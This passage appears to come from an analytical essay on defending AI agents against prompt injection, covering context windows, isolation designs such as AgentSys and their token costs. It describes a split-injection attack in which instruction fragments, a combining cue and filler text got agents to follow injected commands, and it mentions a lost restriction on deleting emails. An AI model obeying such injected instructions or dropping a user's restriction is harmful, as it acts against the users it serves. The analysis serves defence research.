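Sometimes the agent should act on what an outside document says. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives the example of an approval that arrives in external content. A defence that removes all dependence on such content makes the agent ignore even a genuine approval. To avoid this, the system needs some way to verify who gave the approval.

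Restrictions can disappear along with old text. A user's instruction not to contact a customer will drop out of a sliding window unless the software keeps it separately, and a summary may omit it, as happened with the ban on deleting emails. In AgentSys, the main agent has the whole conversation, but the validator receives only the user's initial request. If the user adds a restriction later, neither the validator nor the workers will receive it unless the main agent passes it on.

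### Repeated work

Isolation increases the number of tokens a system processes. On AgentDojo, AgentSys used 3.25 million tokens, about four times the undefended agent's 0.82 million, and CaMeL used 6.09 million.

A sliding window can also require more computation than its length suggests. In the 100-document example, if the agent keeps the full history, a server with prefix caching computes the keys and values of each document only once, for a total of 100 documents. A five-document window drops its oldest document at every step from the sixth on. This changes the text before the four remaining documents, so the server has to process them again as well as the new one. The total is $5 + 95 \times 5 = 480$ documents, although each new token then attends to much less text. Removing several documents at once would reduce the extra computation but leave some of them in the context longer.

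If the agent needs a document again after dropping it, it has to fetch and reread it. This takes time and exposes the agent afresh to any injection in the document. The same applies to a Bing user who ran out of turns and had to repeat the question.

### Attacks split across contexts

An attacker may be able to inject an instruction in pieces. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each instruction into two incomplete fragments and added a cue that led the agent to combine them. They surrounded these with 8,000 tokens of filler and refined the wording over repeated runs. The attack succeeded 61% of the time on average across seven models in email, GitHub and Slack tasks. A comparable attack that kept the instruction whole and used no filler succeeded 33% of the time.

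The fragments also worked when they arrived in separate tool results, but the agent still had both in a single context, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could split an instruction across isolated contexts. It does show that moderate length limits would offer little protection, since 8,000 tokens fit easily into most current windows.

A five-document window would keep two fragments out of the same context only if they arrived at least five steps apart and the agent hadn't copied the first one forward. In AgentSys, separate workers would process the two tool results, so the fragments could reach the same context only if each worker included its fragment in the data it returned. A filter that examined each result separately might find nothing wrong with either, because neither would contain a complete instruction, and the main agent would be the first part of the system to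 receive both.
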